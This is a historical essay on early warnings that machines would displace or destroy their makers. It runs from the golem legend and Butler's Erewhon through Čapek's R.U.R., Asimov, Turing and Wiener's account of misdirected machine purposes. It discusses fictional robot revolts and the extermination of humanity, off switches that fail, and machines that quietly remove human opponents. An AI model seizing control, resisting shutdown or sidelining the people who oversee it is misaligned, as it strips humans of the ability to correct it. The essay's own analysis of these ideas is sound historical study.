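# Early Warnings That Machines Would Turn Against Their Creators: Čapek, Hawking and Bostrom

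## What the warnings claim, and the versions before 1920

For well over a century, playwrights, mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have warned that intelligent machines might displace or destroy the people who build them. They agree on little else, but their warnings share a basic story. People make something with abilities of its own. Because it is useful, they give it more and more of their work and come to depend on it. Then they find they can no longer stop it, either because it resists or because they could not live without it.

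Karel Čapek (1890–1938), a Czech playwright, novelist and journalist, wrote *R.U.R.* (1920), a play in which manufactured workers destroy humanity. Other languages took the word "robot" from it. Stephen Hawking (1942–2018), a British theoretical physicist known for his work on black holes, warned about artificial intelligence in interviews, articles and lectures from 2001 until his death. Nick Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher who worked for many years at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In it he argued that a machine far cleverer than people would be dangerous by default, even without malice.

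A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the machines they depend on. This can happen without a battle, since a country that would starve if it switched a system off has lost control of that system, even if the system obeys every instruction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, so the risk of people surviving forever as livestock also counts. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it actually want, which is difficult mostly because what people ask for often differs from what they want.

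In some versions, people lose control because the machine resents its makers and rises against them. This form, revolt, is familiar from films and requires a machine with something like a grievance.

A machine with a misdirected purpose competently pursues the wrong goal, and it needs no grievance to do so. Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) follows this pattern. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the word that stops it, and splits it with an axe. He then has two brooms, both following his original order and flooding the house.

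The last form is displacement, in which people become unnecessary without any attack. Machines do one job after another better or more cheaply, people hand the jobs over, and eventually they depend on the tolerance of whatever is in charge. Each form calls for a different remedy. Kinder treatment might prevent a revolt, but it would not have prevented the apprentice's flood. A better instruction would have prevented the flood, but it would not help people whom perfectly obedient machines had made unnecessary.

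### The golem and Frankenstein

Before Čapek, Jewish legend already had an artificial servant that ran amok, the golem, which is a figure of clay or dust that its maker brings to life with Hebrew letters or the name of God. The medieval mystics who first wrote down instructions for making one hoped to come closer to God rather than to gain a servant, as the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* (2016) explains, and the procedure mattered more to them than anything a golem might do.

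In the best-known legend, which the Yiddish author I. L. Peretz retold in 1890, Rabbi Loew of Prague puts a magic word into the mouth of a clay figure. The golem protects the ghetto and does heavy labour until one day it flies into a rage, smashing buildings and uprooting trees. The rabbi pulls the word out and the creature crumbles. Rabbi Loew was a real sixteenth-century scholar, but according to Lüdicke's *Legendary Prague* (2016), storytellers linked him to the golem only two hundred years after his death. The Prague version therefore dates from the nineteenth century and is hardly older than Mary Shelley's novel.

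An earlier tale, about Rabbi Eliyahu of Chełm in Poland, is closer to the modern worry. Some legends gave the golem a kind of off switch. Its forehead bore the word *emet*, "truth", and erasing the first letter left *met*, "dead", according to the Jewish Virtual Library. In a letter of 1674, the Christian author Christoph Arnold wrote that Rabbi Eliyahu's golem did the housework and kept growing until the rabbi could no longer reach its forehead. The rabbi ordered it to take off its boots and rubbed out the letter when it bent down, but the falling clay crushed him. The golem obeyed every order, including the one that led to its death. The rabbi had wrongly assumed that he would always be able to reach the switch safely.

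In Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature has a grievance against its maker, which is missing from the Chełm story. Victor Frankenstein, a student of natural science, gives life to a creature made from dead bodies and abandons it in disgust. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, horrifies everyone it approaches, and turns to murder. It then asks Frankenstein for a companion and promises to leave human society for good. He begins the work but tears the second creature apart before it lives, because he fears that the pair might breed and endanger the human species. In return, the creature kills his best friend and his bride. Although the story is otherwise about private revenge, Frankenstein's decision is an early case of an inventor giving up an experiment because of its risk to humanity.

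This is plainly a revolt, and Shelley gives the creature good reasons for it. But her creature is made of flesh and the golem of clay, and each is a single being that one person made in private. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a warning 45 years later about machinery in general, built by a whole society that profits from it.

### Butler's letter of 1863

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was running a sheep station in New Zealand. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and wondered what would follow from applying it to engines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June that year.

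Butler argues that machines, from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, have developed so fast that animals and plants seem to stand still by comparison. He proposes to regard machines as a new kingdom of life. They even undergo a kind of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

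Engineers keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for people. He concludes that we are making our own successors and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He imagines them without cruelty, envy, greed or guilt, and expects people to look up to them as their moral betters.

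People will then stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to people. Butler thinks this could be quite comfortable, because owners look after animals they need, and the machines will need us to feed them, mend them and build their young. He concedes that this last dependence might end if machines came to reproduce by themselves, and that inventors would like nothing better than to make that happen. Meanwhile, more people every day spend their working lives tending machines. He abruptly concludes that people should wage war to the death on machines at once and destroy every one of them. If this is impossible, he argues, that proves his case, since a race that cannot destroy its machines is already in servitude to them.

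Butler's letter is not fully consistent. He says life under the machines will be better than it is now, but does not explain why people should then go to war against them. He also treats the objection that people cannot destroy the machines as proof that the machines already rule them. Nobody could abolish wheat either, and wheat is not our master. Still, the condition he describes, in which people have made something that it is "beyond our power to destroy", is loss of control in nearly the modern sense. People lose control because the machines displace them, without any grudge on the machines' part or a wrong instruction from anyone.

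### The machine chapters of Erewhon

Butler reworked the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a hidden country whose inhabitants have destroyed their advanced machinery. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The treatise takes up three chapters, and its unnamed Erewhonian writer considers objections that the letter had ignored.

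*The Book of the Machines* answers the objection that machines are not conscious. Its writer argues that an observer of the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have called it impossible for consciousness to arise there. A mollusc has little consciousness, yet more conscious animals came after it. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots straight towards the window. If that behaviour already involves some consciousness, the better engines contain the germ of it too. If it does not, conscious human beings descend from things that had none, and conscious machines may likewise descend from unconscious ones. The writer insists that he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are changing, and he wants people to check the movement "while we can still check it". He doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense, even if people hope to keep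 the machines in order through their own moral influence.

A stronger objection is that machines exist only because they serve us, and that we scrap any machine that stops serving. The writer replies, in the chapter headed *The Machines* (continued), that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every tool, every garment and all knowledge of how to make them. The writer also explains why nobody stops this process. Machines cannot compete with one another, so people compete on their behalf. Those who adopt the best machines prosper, while those who hold back fall behind and perhaps die. Each decision to adopt a machine makes sense to the person making it, but together these decisions create a dependence that nobody chose. This is the best argument in the treatise, and it does not require machines to think.

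The writer's answers on reproduction and free will are more clever than convincing. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet no one denies that clover has a reproductive system, so the writer argues that people may be part of the reproductive system of machines. The writer also argues that an engine driver seems freer than his engine, but stops only where others have told him to and works for food and warmth much as the engine runs on coal and water.

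In *The Machines* (concluded), Butler fills the gap in his letter. He repeats, almost word for word, the picture of a contented life as the machines' domestic animals, but now attributes it to the writer's opponents. They add that the change is thousands of years off and will be too slow for anyone to resent, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. The writer has no argument against them and says only that he shrinks from the thought of anything surpassing his race, just as he would shrink from believing that his remotest ancestors were other than human.

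His remedy is milder than the one in the letter. Since people would die without any machines, he asks his country to destroy only the improvements of the last three hundred years. He accepts that suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the population without any extra food. The parties argue for years over the mangle, a device washerwomen use to press laundry, and finally settle on 271 years, which is just long enough to include it. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

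Only one Erewhonian seriously defends machines, and he loses the debate. He argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred passengers own together. On this account, machines extend human abilities and are not a rival species to fear. He does worry that they will make life so easy that people degenerate.

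### How seriously Butler meant it

The first edition of *Erewhon* sold out in about three weeks, and some reviewers took the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin. Butler protested in his *Preface to Second Edition* (1872) that he had the deepest admiration for Darwin. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said he was surprised that no reviewer had recognised the book they were aimed at, but he declined to name it. He told Darwin privately that it was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by arguing from similarities between nature and revelation.

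The author says he deliberately made the reasoning from organisms to engines bad. The text supports this, since the treatise's writer bases his final appeal on the horror of having non-human ancestors. The author admired Darwin and is unlikely to have expected readers to share that horror.

That does not make the whole thing a hoax. Butler kept returning to the subject for nine years. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901) he recalled a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view. It became the basis for the last part of the machine chapters, which contains the defence of machines as limbs. He wrote that the biological theory in his later book *Life and Habit* also came from that article, and that he still believed the theory to be "quite sound". He did not endorse the warning in this way. Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, finds the targets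 of the satire generally hard to identify, though he reads the treatment of the mangle as a serious comment on the Poor Law, which drove the destitute into workhouses. Poor families could earn a living with a mangle, and they lost that living if they lost the machine.

Butler probably did not believe that steam engines would rule the earth, and he was not asking anyone to smash them. But his admission covers only the analogies. The clover and the potato show that machines resemble living things in some respects, though this doesn't show that they have interests of their own. His points about dependence and competition, however, describe how people in an industrial country behave, so anyone can check them without deciding whether an engine is alive. Later readers did not always treat *Erewhon* as a joke. The mathematician Alan Turing cited it in 1951 when he said that we should expect machines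 to take control.

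## Čapek's R.U.R.: manufactured workers who destroy humanity

Butler imagined people losing control of their machines over thousands of years. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, it takes about a lifetime. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company on a remote island that owns the secret recipe for an artificial worker. Its Robots are made of a kind of flesh, not metal. The factory mixes artificial living matter in a kneading trough, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins by the mile. The best grade looks so human that Helena Glory, a young visitor in the first act, mistakes a Robot typist for a woman and then the factory's managers for Robots.

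### The cheapest worker

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923, English acting version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair), a physiologist named Old Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter. He spends ten years using it to copy a man, organ by organ, to prove that God is unnecessary, and the result lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, shuts the old man up in a laboratory and starts again. He reasons that people feel happy, play the piano and like going for walks, but that none of this helps them weave or count, so he leaves it out of his design.

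Harry Domin, the general manager, tells Helena this story and asks her what sort of worker is best. She suggests the most honest and hard-working. Domin says the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. A Robot now costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. Busman, who runs the commercial side, says that factories will fail unless they buy Robots at once.

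Domin admits that workers all over the world will lose their jobs. But he expects that in ten years goods will cost practically nothing, poverty will end, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, answers that there was some virtue in toil. Domin doesn't really dispute this, but says that people who set out to transform the world can't reckon with what gets lost.

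The second act takes place ten years later. Workers in America rose against the Robots and smashed them, and people gave the Robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then turned Robots into soldiers, and many wars followed. Domin, who has married Helena, says that he foresaw these troubles and that they will pass. Helena reads in a week-old newspaper that Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory. She assumes that their commander ordered it, which would mean that the Robots were still obeying orders when the mass killing began.

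A second newspaper reports another week without a single human birth. Dr. Gall, the company's head of physiology, cannot explain it. He says that Robots have made people superfluous, and that one might almost think Nature had taken offence. Universities are petitioning for limits on Robot production because they expect humanity to die out otherwise. But the company's shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them. Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop. Gall replies that nobody has the courage, and that people would stone anyone who tried because having Robots do the work is so convenient.

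Humanity is already dying out before any Robot rebels. Domin gives mankind another hundred years at most. Čapek never supplies a biological cause for the sterility, which is the weakest part of the story scientifically, but its meaning as a picture of displacement is clear enough. Obedient workers have left people with nothing to do, and people are disappearing without anyone attacking them.

### The revolt and the burnt formula

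In the first act, the Robots want nothing. Sulla, a Robot typist, says without fear that she would let someone cut her open. Now and then a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", regard it as a defect, and send the Robot to the stamping mill to be ground up. Helena thinks these fits are signs of a soul. Gall is giving the Robots nerves that feel pain so that they will stop breaking their fingers in the machinery.

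Helena came to the island to liberate the Robots, and she never quite gives up. She persuades Gall to make them more human, hoping that they will then understand people and not hate them. Three years before the revolt, he secretly begins altering a few hundred of them, and he says he mainly changed their "irritability". One of them is Radius, whose brain is better than any human's. Helena puts him in charge of the library so that he can read everything and prove that Robots are people's equals. Radius later smashes statues and tells her that he wants to be master over people.

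Radius should go to the mill under the company's rules. Gall pricks him with a needle, threatens him with the mill and listens to his heart, which flutters like a frightened man's. Radius is plainly afraid of death, though Sulla could not say whether she was. Helena has him spared. He later leads the siege of the island, and when Fabry, the chief engineer, takes aim at him, Helena stops the shot.

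The Robots form their first organisation in the French port of Le Havre. In a leaflet, it orders Robots everywhere to kill every man and woman, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work. The Robots seize the firearms, the telegraphs and the ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

Domin is less alarmed than he should be, because he has old Rossum's manuscript. Robots wear out after about twenty years and cannot breed, so they depend on whoever has the formula to make more. Butler had seen the same dependence in steam engines. Afterwards, Domin plans to replace the single factory making Universal Robots with one in every country, making "National Robots" of different colours and languages. People will stir up misunderstandings between them, so that each Robot hates those from every other factory and they never unite again. Hallemeier, who trains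 the Robots, looks forward to Swedish and Czechoslovakian ones. Čapek wrote this two years after Czechoslovakia was founded at the end of a war between nations, and the plan is almost certainly a joke about nationalism. It would also give every country that already uses Robots to massacre civilians a Robot army built to hate foreigners.

The managers do not know that Helena burned both copies of the manuscript that morning. She had just heard from Gall about the births and wanted to put an end to the factory. The managers vote to sell the formula to the Robots in return for safe passage. Busman had suggested also shelling the factory once they were at sea, but Domin insists on an honest sale. When they find the strong-box empty, Busman runs out to buy the Robots off with half a billion in cash and dies on the railing that his colleagues have electrified. The Robots break in and kill everyone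 except Alquist.

Radius spares Alquist because "He works with his hands like the Robots", and orders him to build for them. This is consistent with the Robots' leaflet, which calls man a parasite, because Alquist spends his days laying bricks and is the one man on the island to whom the charge does not apply. But the choice is a terrible mistake, because Gall might have recovered the process for making Robots after years of experiments, while Alquist, a builder, has no idea where to start.

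A year later, in the epilogue, the Robots have mined a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, but nobody is left to use what they make. Eight million Robots have died, and their machines produce only shapeless clods of flesh instead of new Robots. Radius offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula, which shows that Domin was right about its value, but Alquist cannot help. He then watches two young Robots, Primus and a girl Gall modelled on Helena, and tests them by threatening to dissect one, then the other. Each offers to die in the other's place. He calls them Adam and Eve and lets them go.

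The lost formula is the least believable part of the plot. The Spectator's review, *R.U.R. at St. Martin's* (1923), asked readers to imagine a tragedy in which Mr. Ford loses the formula for his motors. Stepney, a computer scientist, adds in her centenary essay, *R.U.R. and the test of time*, that the Robots ran the factory and should have been able to work out the process from the equipment. She also finds no reason why falling in love should let two sterile creatures have children. These complaints about the last act are fair, but they do not apply to the earlier part of the story, in which people make themselves unnecessary and then arm their replacements.

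### Who is to blame

While they wait to die, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Hallemeier blames only the Robots. This is hard to maintain, since the first Robots had no wishes until someone gave them some. Helena had given Radius the library, where he could read history, and he presents the killing as something learned from humans. When Alquist asks in the epilogue why the Robots killed everyone, Radius says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and tells him to read history.

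Gall blames himself, and events support him, because the leader of the revolt is one of the Robots he changed. Busman objects that Gall changed only a few hundred, or about one in a million. Stepney suggests that both men could be right, because the altered Robots have learned to hate and give the order to kill, and the rest obey it as they obey every order. On this reading, the massacre depends on the obedience that customers were paying for, since the few altered Robots would have been no threat without millions of others to carry out their orders.

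But Gall may not have started it. Robots were gnashing their teeth at least seven years before he began his alterations, and Helena may have been right about what that meant. The Spectator's critic traced their consciousness to the pain nerves, which management had approved as an ordinary safety measure. Bolton (2024) observes in *Prove You're Not a Robot* that it is unclear how much the Robots evolve by themselves and how much Gall makes them what they are.

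Busman's explanation is the number of Robots. He says everyone might have known that they would one day be stronger than people, and that the company did all it could to bring that day sooner. Domin asks whether this is an accusation. Busman answers that the management does not control the output: "It's the demand that controls the output." This is close to Butler's point about competition, and it explains the customers' behavior well, because a manufacturer who refuses to buy Robots goes bankrupt and a government that refuses may lose its next war.

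The excuse is much weaker coming from the people who offer it, because Rossum's Universal Robots is the only producer in the world and guards a secret process. It could cut production whenever it liked without losing orders to a rival. Domin instead plans a hundred new factories, even after he hears of the revolt. Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022), in an online literary journal, presents the story as partly about how the profit motive brings humanity to an end, and Alquist does say that the shareholders' dividends are the ruin of mankind. But greed explains only the shareholders. Domin says that he would not have done an hour's work for dividends, and he sincerely wanted nobody ever again to be broken by other people's machinery.

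Helena is the easiest character to blame, since nearly everything she does makes matters worse. She has the Robots changed, saves Radius twice and burns the manuscript that the humans might have traded for their lives. Reviewers have found her exasperating since 1923. But burning the manuscript made some sense given what she knew. The men had hidden the revolt from her so she wouldn't worry, and nobody had told her they were relying on the manuscript to escape. She knew only that children had stopped being born and that nobody would close the factory.

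Alquist blames everyone, including himself, for destroying mankind for the sake of profit and progress. The plot supports his explanation better than any of the others. Without Gall, the Robots would probably have had no leader. Without the governments, they would have had no weapons or training, and without the manufacturers, there would have been too few of them to win. No one person intended the result or could have caused it alone. Alquist's remedy, a prayer for mankind to return to its labours, is much less convincing than his diagnosis. Domin makes a good reply, that this labour was dreadful and humiliating, and Čapek lets him make it on what he calls the last day of civilisation.

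### What the English versions left out

English-speaking audiences argued about the play from a translation that had lost some of the evidence. The Czech original has a comic prologue and three acts, which Selver's translation turned into three acts and an epilogue. According to Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022), three different English texts are dated 1923. Robert Philmus, a scholar quoted in the teaching blog post *RUR* (2013), called the result "translation by committee" and thought Selver had been blamed too much for it.

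The largest loss is a Robot named Damon, a leader of the revolt whom the English versions merge with Radius. In the acting version Radius goes to the dissecting table, but Alquist cannot bring himself to cut. In the Czech, Alquist cuts into Damon, who, according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, screams and orders him to go on. Damon also has a speech about building a thousand steam-powered mothers that will pour out a river of Robots. His name resembles Domin's, and he shares Domin's ambition for factories to improve on nature. Without him it is easier to miss that the Robots are repeating their makers' mistake.

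Other cuts weaken the motive and the ending. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes a version in which Radius explains after the victory that mankind gave the Robots too little life and that they wanted more. The acting version omits this line. In the Czech text, extracted on kniznice.cz, Domin addresses Adam by name and promises that he will no longer eat his bread in the sweat of his face, but will return to paradise. The acting version keeps the promise and drops Adam. It also stops at the words "Adam" and "Eve", where the Czech Alquist continues with a long speech. Bolton, who teaches Slavic literature at Harvard, describes him sending the pair off with the words from Genesis about dominion over the fish and the birds. A Czech audience could hear the last man alive give the Robots what Domin had promised to humanity.

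### The word "robot" and the first productions

Čapek credited his brother Josef, a painter, with the word "robot". In a short 1933 article, which Bolton quotes, he recalled running to Josef with the idea for the play and complaining that he did not know what to call his workers, because "Labori" sounded too bookish. Josef, who was painting and had a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them Robots. Most dictionaries derive the word from the Czech *robota*, the labour that serfs owed to their lords until the Austrian Empire abolished it in 1848. Bolton thinks it impossible to know what Josef had in mind. Josef may simply have replaced a Latin root for work with a Slavic one. Still, Karel had used *robota* in a book review six months before the play came out, in a passage about machines as iron slaves that had made human slaves unnecessary.

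Prague's National Theatre was due to premiere *R.U.R.* but had to postpone it. An amateur company in the provincial town of Hradec Králové ignored instructions to wait and opened on 2 January 1921. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, the amateurs paid a heavy fine. The Prague production opened later that month, and the play was soon translated into more than thirty languages.

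Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022) records that the Theatre Guild opened the play in New York, at the Garrick Theatre, on 9 October 1922. Alexander Woollcott of the Herald called it "murderous social satire" in the form of a hair-raising melodrama, and The Call's critic took it as a satire on industrial society. A less impressed American newspaper, in a piece reprinted by Blackbird as *Russians at Large*, said that the inventor had gone into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". The phrase is apt because the Rossum company takes orders for fifteen thousand robots at a time, whereas Frankenstein made one creature and refused to make a second.

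The London production was running at St. Martin's Theatre by the beginning of May 1923. The Spectator's critic enjoyed it as a melodrama but thought little of it as a play of ideas. Others took the ideas more seriously. On the afternoon of 21 June, the writer G. K. Chesterton, the playwright Bernard Shaw and Commander Kenworthy, a Member of Parliament, argued about what the play meant before a full house at the same theatre.

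Chesterton assumed the play was about capitalism. The Spectator (1923) reported him as saying that the Victorian free-traders Cobden and Bright were reckless romantics who had committed their country to something they did not understand. He also said that the directors of an over-mechanised society might one day have a "super-Robot" who made exactly what he liked and starved everyone else, until the people overthrew him. Kenworthy saw a lesson about the madness of war and the need for internationalism, and pointed to the scientists' attempt to break up the Robots' unity. The magazine did not report what Shaw said.

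Both readings have some support, but Chesterton's reverses the story. He has the people rise against the machine and its owners, whereas the workers who rise in Čapek's play are themselves the machines, and they make no distinction between owners and people. Kenworthy's reading is better supported, because Domin's National Robots make little sense except as a comment on what governments had just done to their own populations.

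### Čapek's own account

Čapek answered his London critics in the Saturday Review in 1923. Seton Hill University quotes his admission that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". In a longer extract in Delahoyde's *Karel Čapek*, he says he wanted to write a comedy, partly of science and partly of truth. Old Rossum stands for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century and its foolish wish to prove God absurd. Young Rossum has no interest in metaphysics and wants to manufacture. The industry then comes to control the people who think they are its masters. Čapek writes that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", and that Robots must be produced even though, or rather because, they are a war industry.

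The comedy of truth is that each of the characters is partly right. Domin is right that technology frees people from crushing work, Alquist that it demoralises them, and Busman that only industry can meet modern needs. Helena has good reason to fear the whole enterprise, and even the Robots have a case. Čapek thought that most real social conflicts set one decent ideal against another, and that it was a mistake to see them as struggles between truth and wicked error.

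Čapek's reply fits the play better than most interpretations do. It explains why Domin gets such good lines and why nobody wins the argument about blame. The reply is harder to reconcile with the Robots' leaflet, which may be why he called the play a comedy. A grievance may justify a revolt, but it can hardly justify killing every human being, including the American workers who had lost their jobs to Robots.

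Within a few years the Robots had changed so much that Čapek no longer recognised them. In early productions the performers wore human clothes, because the plot requires Helena to mistake the Robots for people. By 1929, Engelsberg Ideas reports, a New York production had dressed them in shiny breastplates and riveted helmets. Čapek protested in a newspaper column of 9 June 1935, which appeared in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. Writing of himself in the third person, he refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He considered that idea either a gross overestimate of mechanics or an insult to life.

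Čapek explained that his Robots came from chemistry. He had imagined a different organic substance in which life might have developed if it had taken another path. He ended by accepting that he had lost, because the world believed in machines more than in life.

Čapek, the writer people most often credit with predicting a machine uprising, said plainly that he had predicted no such thing. In the column, he discusses what Robots are and whether a mechanism could come to life, but he does not dispute his 1923 claim that an industry can escape the control of the people who run it. That claim does not require the product to be alive.

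### Asimov's objection

The best-known reply to Čapek came from Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), an American science-fiction writer who grew tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that engineers build safety into whatever they make, such as handles on knives and insulation on electric wires, and that nobody thinks mankind should do without electricity because bare wires are dangerous. In his view, people who could build a robot could surely build it so that it would not attack them.

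In 1942 Asimov set out such a safeguard in the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. Stepney remarks that Čapek's Robots clearly needed the Three Laws, which came out two decades later.

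This is a reasonable objection to the sort of story Asimov disliked, in which the creature rebels simply because it is a creature. It has less force against *R.U.R.*, because the factory had safeguards. Young Rossum built Robots that wanted nothing, and the managers destroyed any that behaved strangely. Only the company knew how to make new ones. Each of these protections failed because somebody had a reason to remove it or make an exception. Gall altered the design out of love and curiosity, and Helena spared Radius out of pity and burned the formula out of fear for humanity. The company's biggest customers would not have wanted the First Law, because they were governments asking for soldiers, and a Robot that cannot injure a human being is no use as a soldier.

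Asimov knew that his laws were open to this kind of pressure. In his story *Little Lost Robot* (1947), robots at an asteroid base keep interrupting researchers' work by dragging them away from mild radiation. The researchers obtain a few robots with a weakened First Law, and one of these becomes dangerous. The researchers are sensible, well-meaning people who want to get on with the job, as Gall did when he put in the pain nerves.

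The Three Laws would also have done little to prevent the end of human births, which stopped while the Robots were still obeying orders. A robot that must not let people come to harm might have noticed that humanity was dying out, but it could have helped only by refusing the work people demanded or by making decisions for them. Asimov explored the second possibility in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), in which machines that obey the First Law manage the world's economy for humanity's good. They quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence, and people no longer have any say in their future.

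## Turing, Wiener and Good: the warning moves into computer science

When Asimov published *The Evitable Conflict* in 1950, only a few electronic computers existed. Alan Turing (1912–1954) was programming one of them at the University of Manchester. He had earlier designed machines for breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In 1951 he gave two radio talks in which he considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people. His machines are like pupils who overtake their teachers. They have no grievance and do not resemble Čapek's Robots.

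### Turing's learning machines

Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. His heresy was the claim that people could build a machine to think for them. He admitted that the machines of the day mostly repeated one job without variation. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine that could learn from experience, and then educating it.

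Turing's machine would keep a record of what it had done and how well that had worked, and would favour whatever had succeeded in similar situations. A schoolmaster would teach it with two keys, one standing for pleasure and one for pain. Turing wanted the schoolmaster to know nothing about the machine's inner workings, so the person shaping its behaviour would not know what the lessons had changed inside it. A mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state if something went wrong, but could not take part in the lessons.

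Turing then asked what would follow if such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear mistaken because there would be plenty of work in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He predicted that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

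There are good reasons to expect machines to overtake us. A human expert takes decades to train and then dies, whereas a machine can keep everything it has learned. But Turing gave no estimate of how fast the machines would improve, and he covered the step from thinking better to taking control in one sentence, without giving a motive or a method. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the subject, lists the lecture as a warning of a potentially rapid takeover, which reads too much into it. Turing said it would not take long for machines to surpass us in thought, but he expected them to take control only "at some stage" after that. His mention of Butler suggests he was thinking of gradual dependence.

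His other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), was broadcast on 15 May 1951. According to his mother, Turing did not listen to it then, but found the courage to hear the repeat in July. He argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, any digital computer does, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine whose behaviour someone can calculate. To imitate a brain, it would need only the right program, though nobody yet knew how to write one.

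In this talk he also said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the prospect of pigs or rats overtaking us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

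Turing thought the switch might preserve people's authority but could not restore their place as the cleverest things on earth. He did not say whether it would work. The rabbi of Chełm died stopping his golem, which he had to do by reaching its forehead, and a machine cleverer than its owners might be harder to stop.

Turing also answered an objection from Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Nine years later, two men argued publicly about whether a machine could originate anything, over a program that had learned to beat its author at checkers.

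### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always step in and correct a machine, so they laughed at Butler. Wiener replied that Butler had known only machines with power, while the new ones could also think to some degree.

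His main evidence was a program that played checkers, or draughts, on an IBM computer. A simple checkers program gives fixed numerical weights to features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then chooses the move with the highest total. Opponents soon learn how it plays. The IBM program also paused periodically to analyze its past games. It calculated which weights best separated the games it had won from those it had lost, then continued with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy at finishing off an opponent with few pieces left.

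Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion is too strong for checkers, because a programmer who loses to his own program can still turn it off. But the example shows that someone can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do next.

Wiener then argued that this ignorance matters when machines act quickly. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but they might not do so until after it had finished its task. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, people might have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. This is a better account of the switch than Turing's because it explains how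 the switch could fail even if the machine did not resist.

One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by the stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is enough time for a person to react, and the owner could have checked the warehouse. He is ruined because he lacks information, and a machine's speed is only one possible reason for that.

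W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" illustrates the point more sharply. A man uses a talisman that grants its owner three wishes, and he first wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and gives him £200 from the company. The man wishes for his son to come back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to send the ghost away. Each time he got exactly what he asked for, but he hadn't thought to say that he wanted the money without his son's death.

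Wiener expected similar results from any machine that people cannot interfere with after starting it. Before starting such a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Decades later, this became known as the alignment problem.

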